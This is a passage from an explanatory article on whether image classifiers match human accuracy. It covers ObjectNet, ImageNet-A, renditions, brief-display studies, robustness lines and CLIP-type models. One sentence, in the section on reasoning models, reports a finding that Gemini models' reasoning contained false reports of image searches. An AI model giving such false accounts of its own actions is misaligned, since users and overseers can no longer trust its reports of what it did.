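A classifier's score on Borji's ObjectNet boxes therefore shouldn't be compared with the 95% scored by people who saw whole scenes. People would probably score a little higher on the same boxes.

### Correct labels

Wrong labels also lower people's scores. An estimated 5.6% of ImageNet-Sketch's labels are wrong, so a person who identified every image correctly would score only about 94.4%. The same limit applies to a classifier, unless it has learned the same systematic labelling errors from its training data.

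Kul found some mislabelled ObjectNet pictures after the first experiment, so a few of the students' errors were probably correct answers. Some of the 5% that Barbu and colleagues' annotators missed may also have been mislabelled. Correct answers can also be marked wrong when a picture has several correct labels but only one is accepted. The obvious remedy is to accept any correct label, as Shankar and colleagues did.

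### Pictures that nobody has chosen for their difficulty

To clean up the labels, Kul had eight volunteers name the objects and kept only the pictures that all eight named correctly. This removed wrong labels, but it also removed pictures that some people find hard. The eight volunteers' accuracy on the remaining pictures is 100% by construction. The 25 new people, who had unlimited time, scored 94%. This is a better estimate of human accuracy, but it is still too high because the harder pictures had already been removed. Its closeness to the 95% for ObjectNet is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

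ImageNet-A has this problem with both the human and the classifier scores, because it includes only photographs that looked clear to people and that ResNet-50 got wrong. A person and a classifier that were equally accurate on the original pool of photographs could score 100% and 0% on the selected ones. The gap between 90% and ResNet-50's 0% therefore doesn't measure how much better people are at recognising photographs.

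ObjectNet as a whole is closer to an unselected set, because its checkers kept pictures that are hard for people to recognise. However, they removed the photographs of screens, which models classify very easily.

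## Do people keep their lead when they see an image only briefly?

Kul's students recognised fewer ObjectNet pictures when they saw them for 50 milliseconds than for 200. People evidently do something useful with the extra time, and a standard classifier may have no equivalent. It processes every image in a single pass through its layers, using the same number of steps for an easy picture as for a hard one.

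In the brain, signals also travel backwards, from later visual areas to earlier ones. Experimenters can limit this feedback by showing a picture very briefly and then replacing it with a mask. According to *Vision* (2025), feedback reaches the primary visual cortex, the first visual area in the cortex, perhaps 30 to 40 milliseconds after the picture's own signals. If the mask has replaced the picture by then, the neurons there are already responding to the mask. A display of up to about 40 milliseconds therefore comes closest to a single forward pass, while the 200-millisecond displays that Geirhos and colleagues used leave plenty of time for feedback.

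### Flashing ImageNet and ObjectNet pictures

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues measured how long people need to recognise an object. They chose 50 household classes found in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, such as bananas, plungers and safety pins, and took 50 pictures of each class from each set. They cropped every picture to a square around the object, because people can't search a scene in a brief flash. They kept an ObjectNet picture only if the cropped object was centred and clear.

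In each trial, the viewer saw a cross for half a second, then a picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds. A mask made by scrambling the same picture followed. The viewer then clicked one of 50 class names, with no time limit. The five short displays ended before most people could move their eyes to a second point.

The 2,647 participants were Mechanical Turk workers. Forty-two people saw each picture, seven at each duration. The team dropped 229 pictures, mostly because of problems with labelling, cropping or repeat viewing, which left 200,382 answers about 4,771 pictures.

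A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest display at which more than half of the viewers, here at least four out of seven, recognise it. For a minimum viewing time of 100 milliseconds, most viewers must also fail to recognise the picture at 17 and 50 milliseconds and succeed at every longer duration. Guessing has little effect, because a guess among 50 names is right only 2% of the time. But seven viewers is a small sample. If 70% of all people could recognise a picture at a given duration, a group of seven would still give fewer than four correct answers about one time in eight.

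Mayo and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people, 200 of the pictures and a fast monitor. With 10-second displays, accuracy was close to 100%, about 10 points higher than online, probably because the workers at home were more distracted. With 17-millisecond displays, accuracy was half that of the online experiment. Many home monitors fade pictures in and out slowly, so a picture set to appear for 17 milliseconds can stay visible for about twice as long.

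### How many of the pictures are easy?

The paper plots the difficulty of the pictures but doesn't list how many are in each group. The shares below use group sizes inferred from its accuracy tables, since each percentage must be a whole number of pictures divided by the size of the group. The percentages for ImageNet's hardest group, for example, fit a group of 249 pictures. The accuracies are the published figures for a ResNet-50 and the version of CLIP that did best on these ObjectNet pictures.

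| Minimum viewing time | Share of ImageNet pictures | Share of ObjectNet pictures | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ResNet-50 on ObjectNet | CLIP on ImageNet | CLIP on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 9% | 7% | 94.4% | 80.3% | 98.1% | 96.6% |
| 50 ms | 43% | 36% | 95.5% | 79.7% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| 100 ms | 16% | 18% | 85.2% | 62.9% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| 150 ms | 11% | 11% | 84.7% | 53.3% | 92.6% | 85.2% |
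| 250 ms | 5% | 5% | 79.6% | 44.8% | 89.2% | 80.5% |
| 10 s | 15% | 21% | 64.7% | 27.0% | 73.9% | 70.1% |

The groups add up to about 3,300 pictures, and the paper doesn't explain why the other 1,471 are missing. Some may be pictures that most people missed even after 10 seconds. Others may have had inconsistent results, such as most people being right at 50 milliseconds but not at 100.

Mayo and colleagues call the difficulty distributions of ObjectNet and ImageNet "remarkably similar" and conclude that both sets contain too few hard pictures. But ObjectNet is somewhat harder by these counts, with 21% of its pictures in the slowest group compared with 15% of ImageNet's. The full ObjectNet is probably harder than this, because the team left out pictures with unclear objects.

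Their best-known result is that slightly under 90% of benchmark performance comes from pictures that are easy for people. They don't give a cutoff for "easy", and the figure depends heavily on it. Of the ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly, about 89% have a minimum viewing time of 250 milliseconds or less, but only 58% have one of 50 milliseconds or less. With either cutoff, a classifier can fail on most of the pictures that people need longest to recognize and still get a good average.

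### Comparing classifiers with people at each duration

By the same counts, most viewers recognised 44% of the grouped ObjectNet pictures at 50 milliseconds, 62% at 100 and 79% at 250. ResNet-50 classified about 60% of these pictures correctly, so people were behind it at 50 milliseconds, about level at 100 and ahead at 250. CLIP classified 87% correctly, more than people managed at any of the short durations. The exact viewing time at which people match a model is uncertain, because a majority vote is not the same as one person's accuracy and the missing pictures could change the numbers.

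This test was easier for the classifiers than the original ObjectNet study, because Mayo and colleagues gave them cropped objects and fine-tuned all but CLIP on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes.

People are clearly ahead when they have enough time. They were almost perfect in the laboratory even on the hardest pictures, while ResNet-50 got 27% of ObjectNet's slowest group right. In Gordon (2024), *Image recognition accuracy*, an MIT News article about the study, the computer scientist Simon Kornblith said the best systems were "only a bit worse than humans" on such pictures. CLIP got 70% of that group right, which seems too far below people's accuracy to call "a bit worse".

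The gap between the two test sets also grows with difficulty. ResNet-50 scored 14 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet in the fastest group and 38 points lower in the slowest. People had no such gap. Between ResNet-18 and the much larger ResNet-152, accuracy in the slowest group rose from 49.0% to 72.7% on ImageNet and from 20.6% to 30.7% on ObjectNet. The gap widened because ImageNet accuracy rose by more points. Mayo and colleagues concluded that most families of models improve on easy pictures as they get larger but hardly improve on hard ones. This is true of the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet, which they plotted, but not of accuracy.

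CLIP was the exception, with a gap of less than 4 points in the slowest group. This may be partly because it was the only model not fine-tuned on ImageNet, so it was not trained specifically on that set's style of photograph.

It is still unclear why some pictures are slow to recognise. The slow ones look less typical and more often have awkward lighting or hidden parts, but other researchers' labels for the ImageNet pictures showed no clear trend. For example, annotators had marked pose as a distinguishing feature in 21% of the fastest ImageNet pictures and 23% of the slowest. Ordinary photographs rarely show objects in extreme poses, so these figures are weak evidence about how turning a chair upside down would affect recognition.

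### Rotated objects

Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on rotated 3D models but didn't test any people. They looked through the best network's mistakes and judged that a person would avoid many but not all of them. For example, a hammerhead shark seen from an angle that hides its head could be any shark. They also pointed to psychological studies in which people's response times rose in proportion to how far an object was turned, which suggests that people do extra work on rotated objects.

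In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) ran the missing human test. They showed 3D models from 51 ImageNet classes without a background, so that only the pose changed. The set contained 51 upright pictures and 96 rotated ones.

Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150. A flickering coloured mask followed, and they then chose between two names for the picture. Afterwards, everyone saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average. The researchers gave the same pairs of names to five image classifiers and seven vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. For the image classifiers, they took the name with the higher output score as the answer.

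| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP (a successor to CLIP) | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
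| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited time, rotating the objects made no difference to people's scores. When people saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they lost 20 points and scored 70%, about the same as the image classifiers. Guessing between two names gives 50%, so a score of 70% means people recognised only about 40% of the rotated objects and guessed the rest.

The researchers warn that their choice of pictures may be biased against networks. They used Noisy Student, a version of EfficientNet, to select 51 rotated poses that it recognised and 45 that it did not. The wrong name in each pair also came from EfficientNet's guesses, so it was often one that a similar network might also choose. They left EfficientNet out of the comparison.

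The five image classifiers averaged 80.0% on the half of the pictures showing poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on the half showing poses it had missed. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two halves. With unlimited time, people were nearly perfect on the half that EfficientNet had recognised, while the best image classifier scored 82%, so people's lead doesn't depend on pictures chosen to fool a network.

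The tie at 40 milliseconds does depend on the mix. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, whereas its failures make up 47% of their rotated pictures. With the two halves weighted by the lower rate, the image classifiers would average

$$0.855 \times 80.0\% + 0.145 \times 54.2\% \approx 76\%.$$

This is above people's accuracy at 40 milliseconds and below the 88% they reach at 150 milliseconds. The failure rate is approximate, because it comes from Abbas and Deny's earlier experiment, which used other objects and simpler rotations. But on a fairer mix of poses, people who see an image for 40 milliseconds would probably be somewhat less accurate than the classifiers, not level with them.

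### Is the extra time what people have and networks lack?

People may outperform networks because they process an image for longer. On this view, the gap comes from how the two systems work, and a network that makes a single pass is missing something. The clearest evidence is the rise from 69.8% to 88.4% to 98.9% as people get more time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the time could be used for gathering more evidence from the picture, for feedback within the visual system, or for later exchanges with other parts of the brain, including those that direct eye movements. Those later exchanges probably start after about 150 milliseconds, so they can't explain the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

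The other interpretation is that a brief display mainly handicaps people. A mask interrupts feedback, but it also removes the picture, whereas a network has access to every pixel until it finishes. Someone who misses a rotated violin at 40 milliseconds may have lacked information rather than a processing step. People still recognised most of the upright pictures at 40 milliseconds, which is some evidence against this interpretation. But it isn't conclusive, because an unusual view might require finer detail than a familiar one.

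The second reading has a strong practical point, because someone who sorts photographs or checks a label can usually look for as long as they need. Accuracy without a time limit is therefore the right human figure for judging whether a classifier could replace them. Geirhos and colleagues' finding that the best models beat people on most of their test sets applies only to brief displays, as Ollikka and colleagues point out. They add that those sets mostly changed local texture, not the overall arrangement of the object. Brief displays are useful for studying how recognition works.

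Several studies have found that models struggle where people are slow. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), vision-language models were least accurate on the geometric concepts that took people longest (correlation −0.73). The study attributes this to the models' lack of step-by-step visual processing. Mayo and colleagues similarly found that a ResNet-50 settled on its answers in later layers for pictures with long minimum viewing times. Correlations like these are weak evidence about the cause, because an unclear picture can be hard for any observer, however they process it.

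*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) addresses this problem with a network that can vary how long it spends on each picture. The network tended to take longer on pictures that slowed people down (correlation 0.299). Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about the label, explained only a small part of this correlation. According to the study, this does not show that people and the network use the same mechanism.

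The best evidence that extra time isn't necessary is Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 97.7% on the rotated objects even though the researchers had asked for an answer of one or two words, leaving no room for written reasoning. They could not tell why it did so well, but the 3D models were available online and may have been in its training data. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) gives a second example. VGGT, a network that learned from several views of the same scene, matched people at judging 3D shape with a fixed number of layers, and the layer at which it reached its answer predicted how long people took. So even if people need time for such judgements, a suitably trained network may be able to do the equivalent work in one pass.

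### Models that reason at length about an image

Since 2024, developers have released models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can compare the same model with and without this step. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) uses the number of words or word fragments a model writes as a counterpart to human reaction time. If lack of time were the main problem, longer reasoning should help most on pictures that people take longer to recognize. No one seems to have published such a test on ObjectNet or on Ollikka and colleagues' rotated objects, so the evidence comes from other visual tasks.

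On these tasks, reasoning has helped little with plain perception. *MOAT* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash got slightly worse with built-in reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly better. Reasoning did help with reading blurry text, where the context offers clues. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found no notable gains from reasoning on visual problems when comparing models in the same family, and noted that the reasoning of Gemini models contained false reports of image searches. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) found that the reasoning versions of one model family, InternVL-3.5, did worse than the ordinary versions, and that reasoning rarely corrected mistakes on pictures with a distribution shift.

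Two tests from 2026 show larger gains from reasoning, but mainly when a model has to combine several pieces of information. *OVO-S-Bench* compared nine pairs of models on video. On average, reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.0 points on questions about the current view and raised it by 3.9 on questions that required combining frames. In *From Perception to Integration*, four vision-language models scored 87% to 91% without reasoning on simple judgements, such as recognising a partly hidden shape. On questions that combined such judgements, reasoning added 40.8 points on average, although 16.6% of the attempts reached the length limit before giving an answer.

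The benefit of reasoning may also depend on the model. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) asks models to classify astronomical images into five classes. Reasoning helped the strongest models most and made the smallest one clearly worse. Naming an unfamiliar-looking object in a specialist image is closer to the ObjectNet task than answering questions about a video is, so strong models might also gain from reasoning on ObjectNet.

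These experiments test the extra-time explanation only indirectly. The models' additional steps are written text, whereas feedback in the brain changes how the visual areas respond to the picture. If a model's initial description of an upside-down chair is poor, the model may simply reason at length from that description. A closer test would give a network more rounds of visual processing on the same rotated objects and measure whether its accuracy rises as people's does between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

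## Did better ImageNet scores carry over to these test sets?

Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 56.5% for AlexNet in 2012 to 85.4% for the best network trained only on ImageNet that Taori and colleagues tested in 2020. Networks may have become better at recognising objects, or researchers may have fitted their designs to the peculiarities of ImageNet's photographs. If the gains came only from such fitting, newer networks should do no better than older ones on images from elsewhere.

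Models with higher ImageNet scores also did better on these test sets, and their ImageNet scores predicted by how much. Taori and colleagues ran 204 models under 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They list 78 standard models, 86 that use some method meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data, but don't account for the other ten. The conditions included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and sets of video frames, along with many artificial changes such as noise and blur. An appendix adds ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

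### A line through the standard models

For each test set, the researchers plotted every model's accuracy on the shifted images against its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Where a test set has only some of ImageNet's classes, they measured ordinary accuracy on those classes alone. After they rescaled both axes, the standard models lay close to a straight line. The share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for, $r^2$, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch followed the same general pattern.

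The exception is ImageNet-A, whose filter caused a sharp bend in the plot at ResNet-50's accuracy, so Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines that meet there.

The rescaling is needed because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, while a straight line goes on forever. Take two standard networks on ImageNet-R. ResNet-50 scores 92.1% on ordinary photographs and 36.1% on renditions, and ResNet-152 scores 93.2% and 41.3%. A straight line through these raw percentages rises by 4.7 points for each ordinary point, so it predicts a score of minus 45% for a network with an ordinary accuracy of 74.9%. Taori and colleagues therefore replaced each accuracy $a$ with its logit,

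$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a},$$

which has no upper or lower limit. The same two networks then give a prediction of about 8%. (A line through two points is only an illustration, and the real fit uses all the standard models.) The logit also stretches the scale near the top, where each extra point is harder to gain. A rise from 90% to 93.1% counts as much as one from 50% to 60%, because both multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by 1.5.

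### Effective robustness

A network can score higher on shifted images just because it is a better classifier in general. To separate this from any special ability to handle the shift, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy, converted back into a percentage. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however high its score.

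ResNet-50 has an ordinary accuracy of 92.1%, and the version trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has 92.0%, so the line predicts nearly the same score on renditions for both. They actually score 36.1% and 46.8%, a difference of 10.7 points that better ordinary accuracy can't explain. Taori and colleagues put the augmented network 10.2 points above the line, which implies a prediction of about 36.6% and puts plain ResNet-50 slightly below the line.

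ResNet-152 scores 5.2 points higher than ResNet-50 on renditions, but its ordinary accuracy is also 1.1 points higher, and the line's slope comes from gains like this. Hendrycks and colleagues count the result as evidence that larger models are more robust. A larger standard model mostly moves along the line, however, so it gains little effective robustness. The two conclusions are compatible, because the larger network does make fewer mistakes on renditions, but so would most other networks that were equally good on photographs.

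A classifier can gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate. If ResNet-50 guessed at random among the 200 classes for half of the pictures, its ordinary accuracy would fall to about 46% and its accuracy on renditions to about 18%. The gap between them would shrink from 56 points to 28. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that mixing a model with random guesses in this way lifts it above the line.

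Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when a method is added to a given model. DeepAugment with AugMix improves both effective and relative robustness on ImageNet-R, but adversarial training often improves only effective robustness. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

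### The dispute over augmentation

Taori and colleagues concluded that methods designed for robustness gave little or no consistent benefit on natural shifts. Training on more data was the main exception, but its effects were small and uneven on the sets in their main analysis. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's collection had −0.2. Networks trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet's training images were less accurate but stayed on the line.

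Robustness to artificial image changes was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar damage, and −0.05 for adversarial pixel changes.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed. They presented the gains from augmentation on ImageNet-R as clear evidence against the idea that robustness methods can't help with natural shifts. They were answering an early version of the other team's paper, which covered ImageNetV2 and one set of video frames. Their own experiments covered different shifts:

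| Test images | Augmentation added to ResNet-50 | Change on these images (points) | Change on ordinary images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | DeepAugment and AugMix | +10.7 | −0.1 |
| Blurry photographs from the web | DeepAugment and AugMix | +7.0 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-A | DeepAugment and AugMix | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| French shopfronts | AugMix | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| French shopfronts | DeepAugment | −2.4 | −3.3 |
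| Clothing at other sizes, angles and degrees of occlusion | AugMix | +2.2 | +2.8 |

(The clothing scores are average precision, a measure for pictures that show several items, and not accuracy.)

The gains on renditions and blurry photographs are large, and ordinary accuracy doesn't explain them. The other gains are small. On the clothing pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues found that no method helped much more than its ordinary accuracy would explain, the same pattern the other team had reported. They concluded that no method they tested helped on every shift.

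In the published version of their paper, Taori and colleagues added the DeepAugment networks to their collection. They confirmed the gain on ImageNet-R but found no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. For the ResNet-50 with both augmentations, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1 points. The two teams therefore hardly disagree about the measurements. Augmentation can help on natural shifts, but success on ImageNet-R does not carry over to natural shifts in general.

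The kind of shift probably explains the difference. AugMix and DeepAugment distort texture and fine detail, which renditions and blur also change, but they don't show a network upside-down chairs or the architecture of French shops. The correlations fit this account. Across all the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to artificial damage and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35, but it was 0.76 among the models with robustness methods other than adversarial training.

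Besides networks trained with augmentation, one adversarially trained network with extra layers for removing noise from its internal features also did well on renditions. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate there than the network it was based on. Taori and colleagues leave open why this kind of training helps.

### Why there is a line at all

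Older theory gave no reason to expect accuracy on these test sets to rise with ImageNet accuracy. It limits how far a model's accuracy on shifted images can differ from its accuracy on ordinary ones, but within that limit, two models with the same ImageNet accuracy could score very differently on the new images.

Miller and colleagues also looked for the pattern outside ImageNet. They used more than 3,000 trained models, including old methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours, and found close fits for small everyday pictures, satellite images and computer-rendered objects. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, $r^2$ was 0.996 across 219 models. ImageNetV2 was the only natural shift from ImageNet in their main results, so the evidence for ObjectNet and the two sets of renditions still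 comes from the earlier study.

They also offer a simple theory. Imagine two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. Its accuracy depends on how many standard deviations separate the centre of each cloud from the boundary. Now let the shift multiply the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread of the clouds by $\gamma$. Every classifier's margin, measured in standard deviations, is then multiplied by the same number:

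$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit, converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations and behaves much like the logit. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% ordinary accuracy (2 standard deviations) falls to 91.9% (1.4), and one with 84.1% (1) falls to 75.8% (0.7). The better classifier stays ahead and loses 5.8 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the other.

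The shift may also push the clouds in a random direction. This hardly matters when there are many dimensions, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the one any given classifier relies on.

The theory assumes that the data form round clouds, which real photographs don't, so it doesn't prove that ImageNet models must follow a line. It is more useful for showing when the linear relation could fail. The relation can fail if somebody who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, and filtering ImageNet-A with ResNet-50 was roughly such a choice. It can also fail if a model's extra training data contain information about the shift, which would put that model above the line.

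### Where the line breaks

For some natural shifts, networks' accuracies on the original and shifted data don't fall along a line. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each network's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals would have been almost useless for choosing among those networks.

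Results with artificial noise matched the theory. $r^2$ was only 0.44 when the researchers added the same amount of random noise in every direction to small pictures, but 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the pictures themselves.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. This can happen when noisy training data is combined with many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, or when shortcuts overshadow the features that define a class. The paper proves a lower bound on the shifted error for a linear classifier, which establishes that the danger exists but not how common it is among image networks. ImageNet has a fair number of wrong labels and plenty of shortcuts, but standard models with higher ImageNet accuracy still generally do better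 on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

Fitting the line also requires labelled images from the new source. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a way to estimate the line without labels. Where accuracies follow a line, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer tends to follow a line with the same slope and intercept, and measuring agreement requires no labels. The method still works only where accuracies follow a line, which they don't on the tumour slides.

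### What this means for the superhuman claim

Networks that scored higher on ImageNet after 2012 also tended to score higher on ObjectNet's photographs and on renditions, which their designers had mostly never used. The rise in ImageNet scores was therefore not just the result of fitting one benchmark. This correlation doesn't show how the networks improved, because a network could do better on both ImageNet and the newer test sets by using cues that happen to be present in both.

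But networks on this line score much lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and people don't. The five people whom Shankar and colleagues trained scored within one point of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNetV2. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points for a network with Noisy Student's ImageNet accuracy (88.3%). Noisy Student actually dropped 7.5 points, even though it was trained on 300 million extra images. A network that matches people on ImageNet is therefore likely to do worse than they do on new photographs, even when those photographs were collected to resemble the old ones.

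The remaining gap was much larger on the harder sets. On ObjectNet, it stayed at 40 points or more even as networks improved. Among the networks Taori and colleagues tested that had no extra training data, the best scored 57.8% on ImageNet-R. Models trained on huge collections of web images have since scored far above the line, though *LAION-C* (2025) cautions that this may be only because their training data included such images.

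## Have later models reached the human figures?

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that can sort pictures into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet's labels. Most of the highest scores since then come from models that work the same way. On ImageNet-A, these models have passed the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. On ObjectNet, the highest score found is about 7 points below the human figure of 95%. Neither ImageNet-R nor ImageNet-Sketch has a human figure for the whole set, but the best models are so close to a perfect score on ImageNet-R that people can't be far ahead.

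### Classifying by matching names

CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into another vector of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with the text that went with it. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the model, describes the training task: given a picture and 32,768 pieces of text, work out which text belongs to the picture. Let $u$ be the picture's vector and $v_j$ the vector of text $j$, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is the product $u \cdot v_j$, and the model's probability for text $j$ is

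$$p_j = \frac{e^{\,u \cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,u \cdot v_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the closest match. Training raises the probability of the right text, so the vectors of a picture and its own text move together and those of mismatched pairs move apart.

Zero-shot classification replaces the 32,768 texts with one text per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The model then picks the class whose text is most similar to the picture. Changing the classes only requires new text, but the wording affects the score, and OpenAI says that finding good wording can take trial and error.

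Published results also come from two other methods, linear probing and full fine-tuning. All three methods give each class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot u$ and pick the class with the highest score, but they obtain the class vector $w_c$ differently. In zero-shot classification, the text encoder produces $w_c$ from the class name. A linear probe learns $w_c$ from ImageNet's labelled photographs and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Full fine-tuning uses those photographs to learn $w_c$ and adjust the image encoder.

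Linear probes and fine-tuned networks are trained on ImageNet, unlike zero-shot models. This training mainly improves accuracy on ImageNet itself. A linear probe raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost 10 points, but OpenAI found no average gain on seven other test sets that measure robustness.

### CLIP and a ResNet with similar ImageNet accuracy

OpenAI reports that CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet and closed up to 75% of the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) lists scores on all four test sets for ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, and for a ResNet-101. The third row below shows SigLIP-B/16, a later CLIP-type model whose ImageNet accuracy is close to the ResNet's. Its scores come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

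| Model | Method | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Trained on ImageNet | 77.2% | 36.6% | 4.5% | 39.8% | 27.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot | 63.4% | 44.1% | 31.4% | 69.2% | 42.3% |
| SigLIP-B/16 | Zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.7% | 45.1% | 90.2% | 67.9% |

The small CLIP is 14 points worse than the ResNet on ImageNet and still beats it on all four test sets, by 8 points on ObjectNet and 29 on ImageNet-R. A ResNet with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would do worse than this one, because standard networks with lower ImageNet scores also score lower elsewhere. SigLIP-B/16 allows a fairer comparison. It is one point behind the ResNet on ImageNet and ahead by 34 points on ObjectNet, 41 on ImageNet-A, 50 on ImageNet-R and 40 on ImageNet-Sketch. (The lead on ImageNet-A flatters SigLIP, since the filter that built the set used a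 close relative of ResNet-101.)

SigLIP-B/16 recognises 90% of ImageNet-R's renditions but only 45% of ImageNet-A's photographs. Renditions were mostly a problem for networks trained on few of them, whereas many objects in ImageNet-A are small, and this SigLIP takes images at only 224 by 224 pixels. A larger SigLIP that takes images at 384 by 384 pixels scored 76.5% on ImageNet-A, a gain of 31 points, compared with 5 points on ImageNet-R. Model size and resolution changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

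### The highest scores

Bolya and colleagues work mainly at Meta, and their own model is also called Perception Encoder. They trained it on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then on 22 million captioned videos. The last column of this table comes from their comparison of zero-shot models, which includes Google's CoCa and SigLIP 2. The scores at release come from networks trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | Score at release | Small CLIP, 2021 (zero-shot) | Human figure | First model found at or above it | Highest score found (all zero-shot) |
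|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | 29% (ResNet-152) | 44.1% | about 95%, preliminary | None | 88.2% (Perception Encoder, 2025) |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2% (DenseNet-121) | 31.4% | about 90%, estimate | CoCa, 90.2% (2022) | 92.6% (Perception Encoder, 2025) |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% (ResNet-50) | 69.2% | None | – | 96.6% (SigLIP 2, 2025) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12.0% (AlexNet) | 42.3% | None for the full set | – | 77.6% (CoCa, 2022) |

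Bolya and colleagues write that their model beats all other contrastive models (those trained like CLIP) "across the board" on zero-shot tasks, but their table shows small exceptions. SigLIP 2 is 0.1 points ahead on ImageNet-R, and both CoCa and SigLIP 2 are about a point ahead on ImageNet-Sketch.

The best scores on the two sets of renditions have hardly changed since 2022. CoCa scored 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 77.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, and three years later the best models scored 96.6% and 77.4%. Over the same period the best score rose from 82.7% to 88.2% on ObjectNet and from 90.2% to 92.6% on ImageNet-A. Smaller models can also now do about as well as much larger earlier ones. A Perception Encoder with 0.3 billion parameters in its image encoder scores 84.7% on ObjectNet and 89.0% on ImageNet-A, while a version of EVA, an earlier model, with 17.5 billion scores 83.6% and 88.9%. The smaller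 model, however, learned from a larger Perception Encoder with about 1.9 billion.

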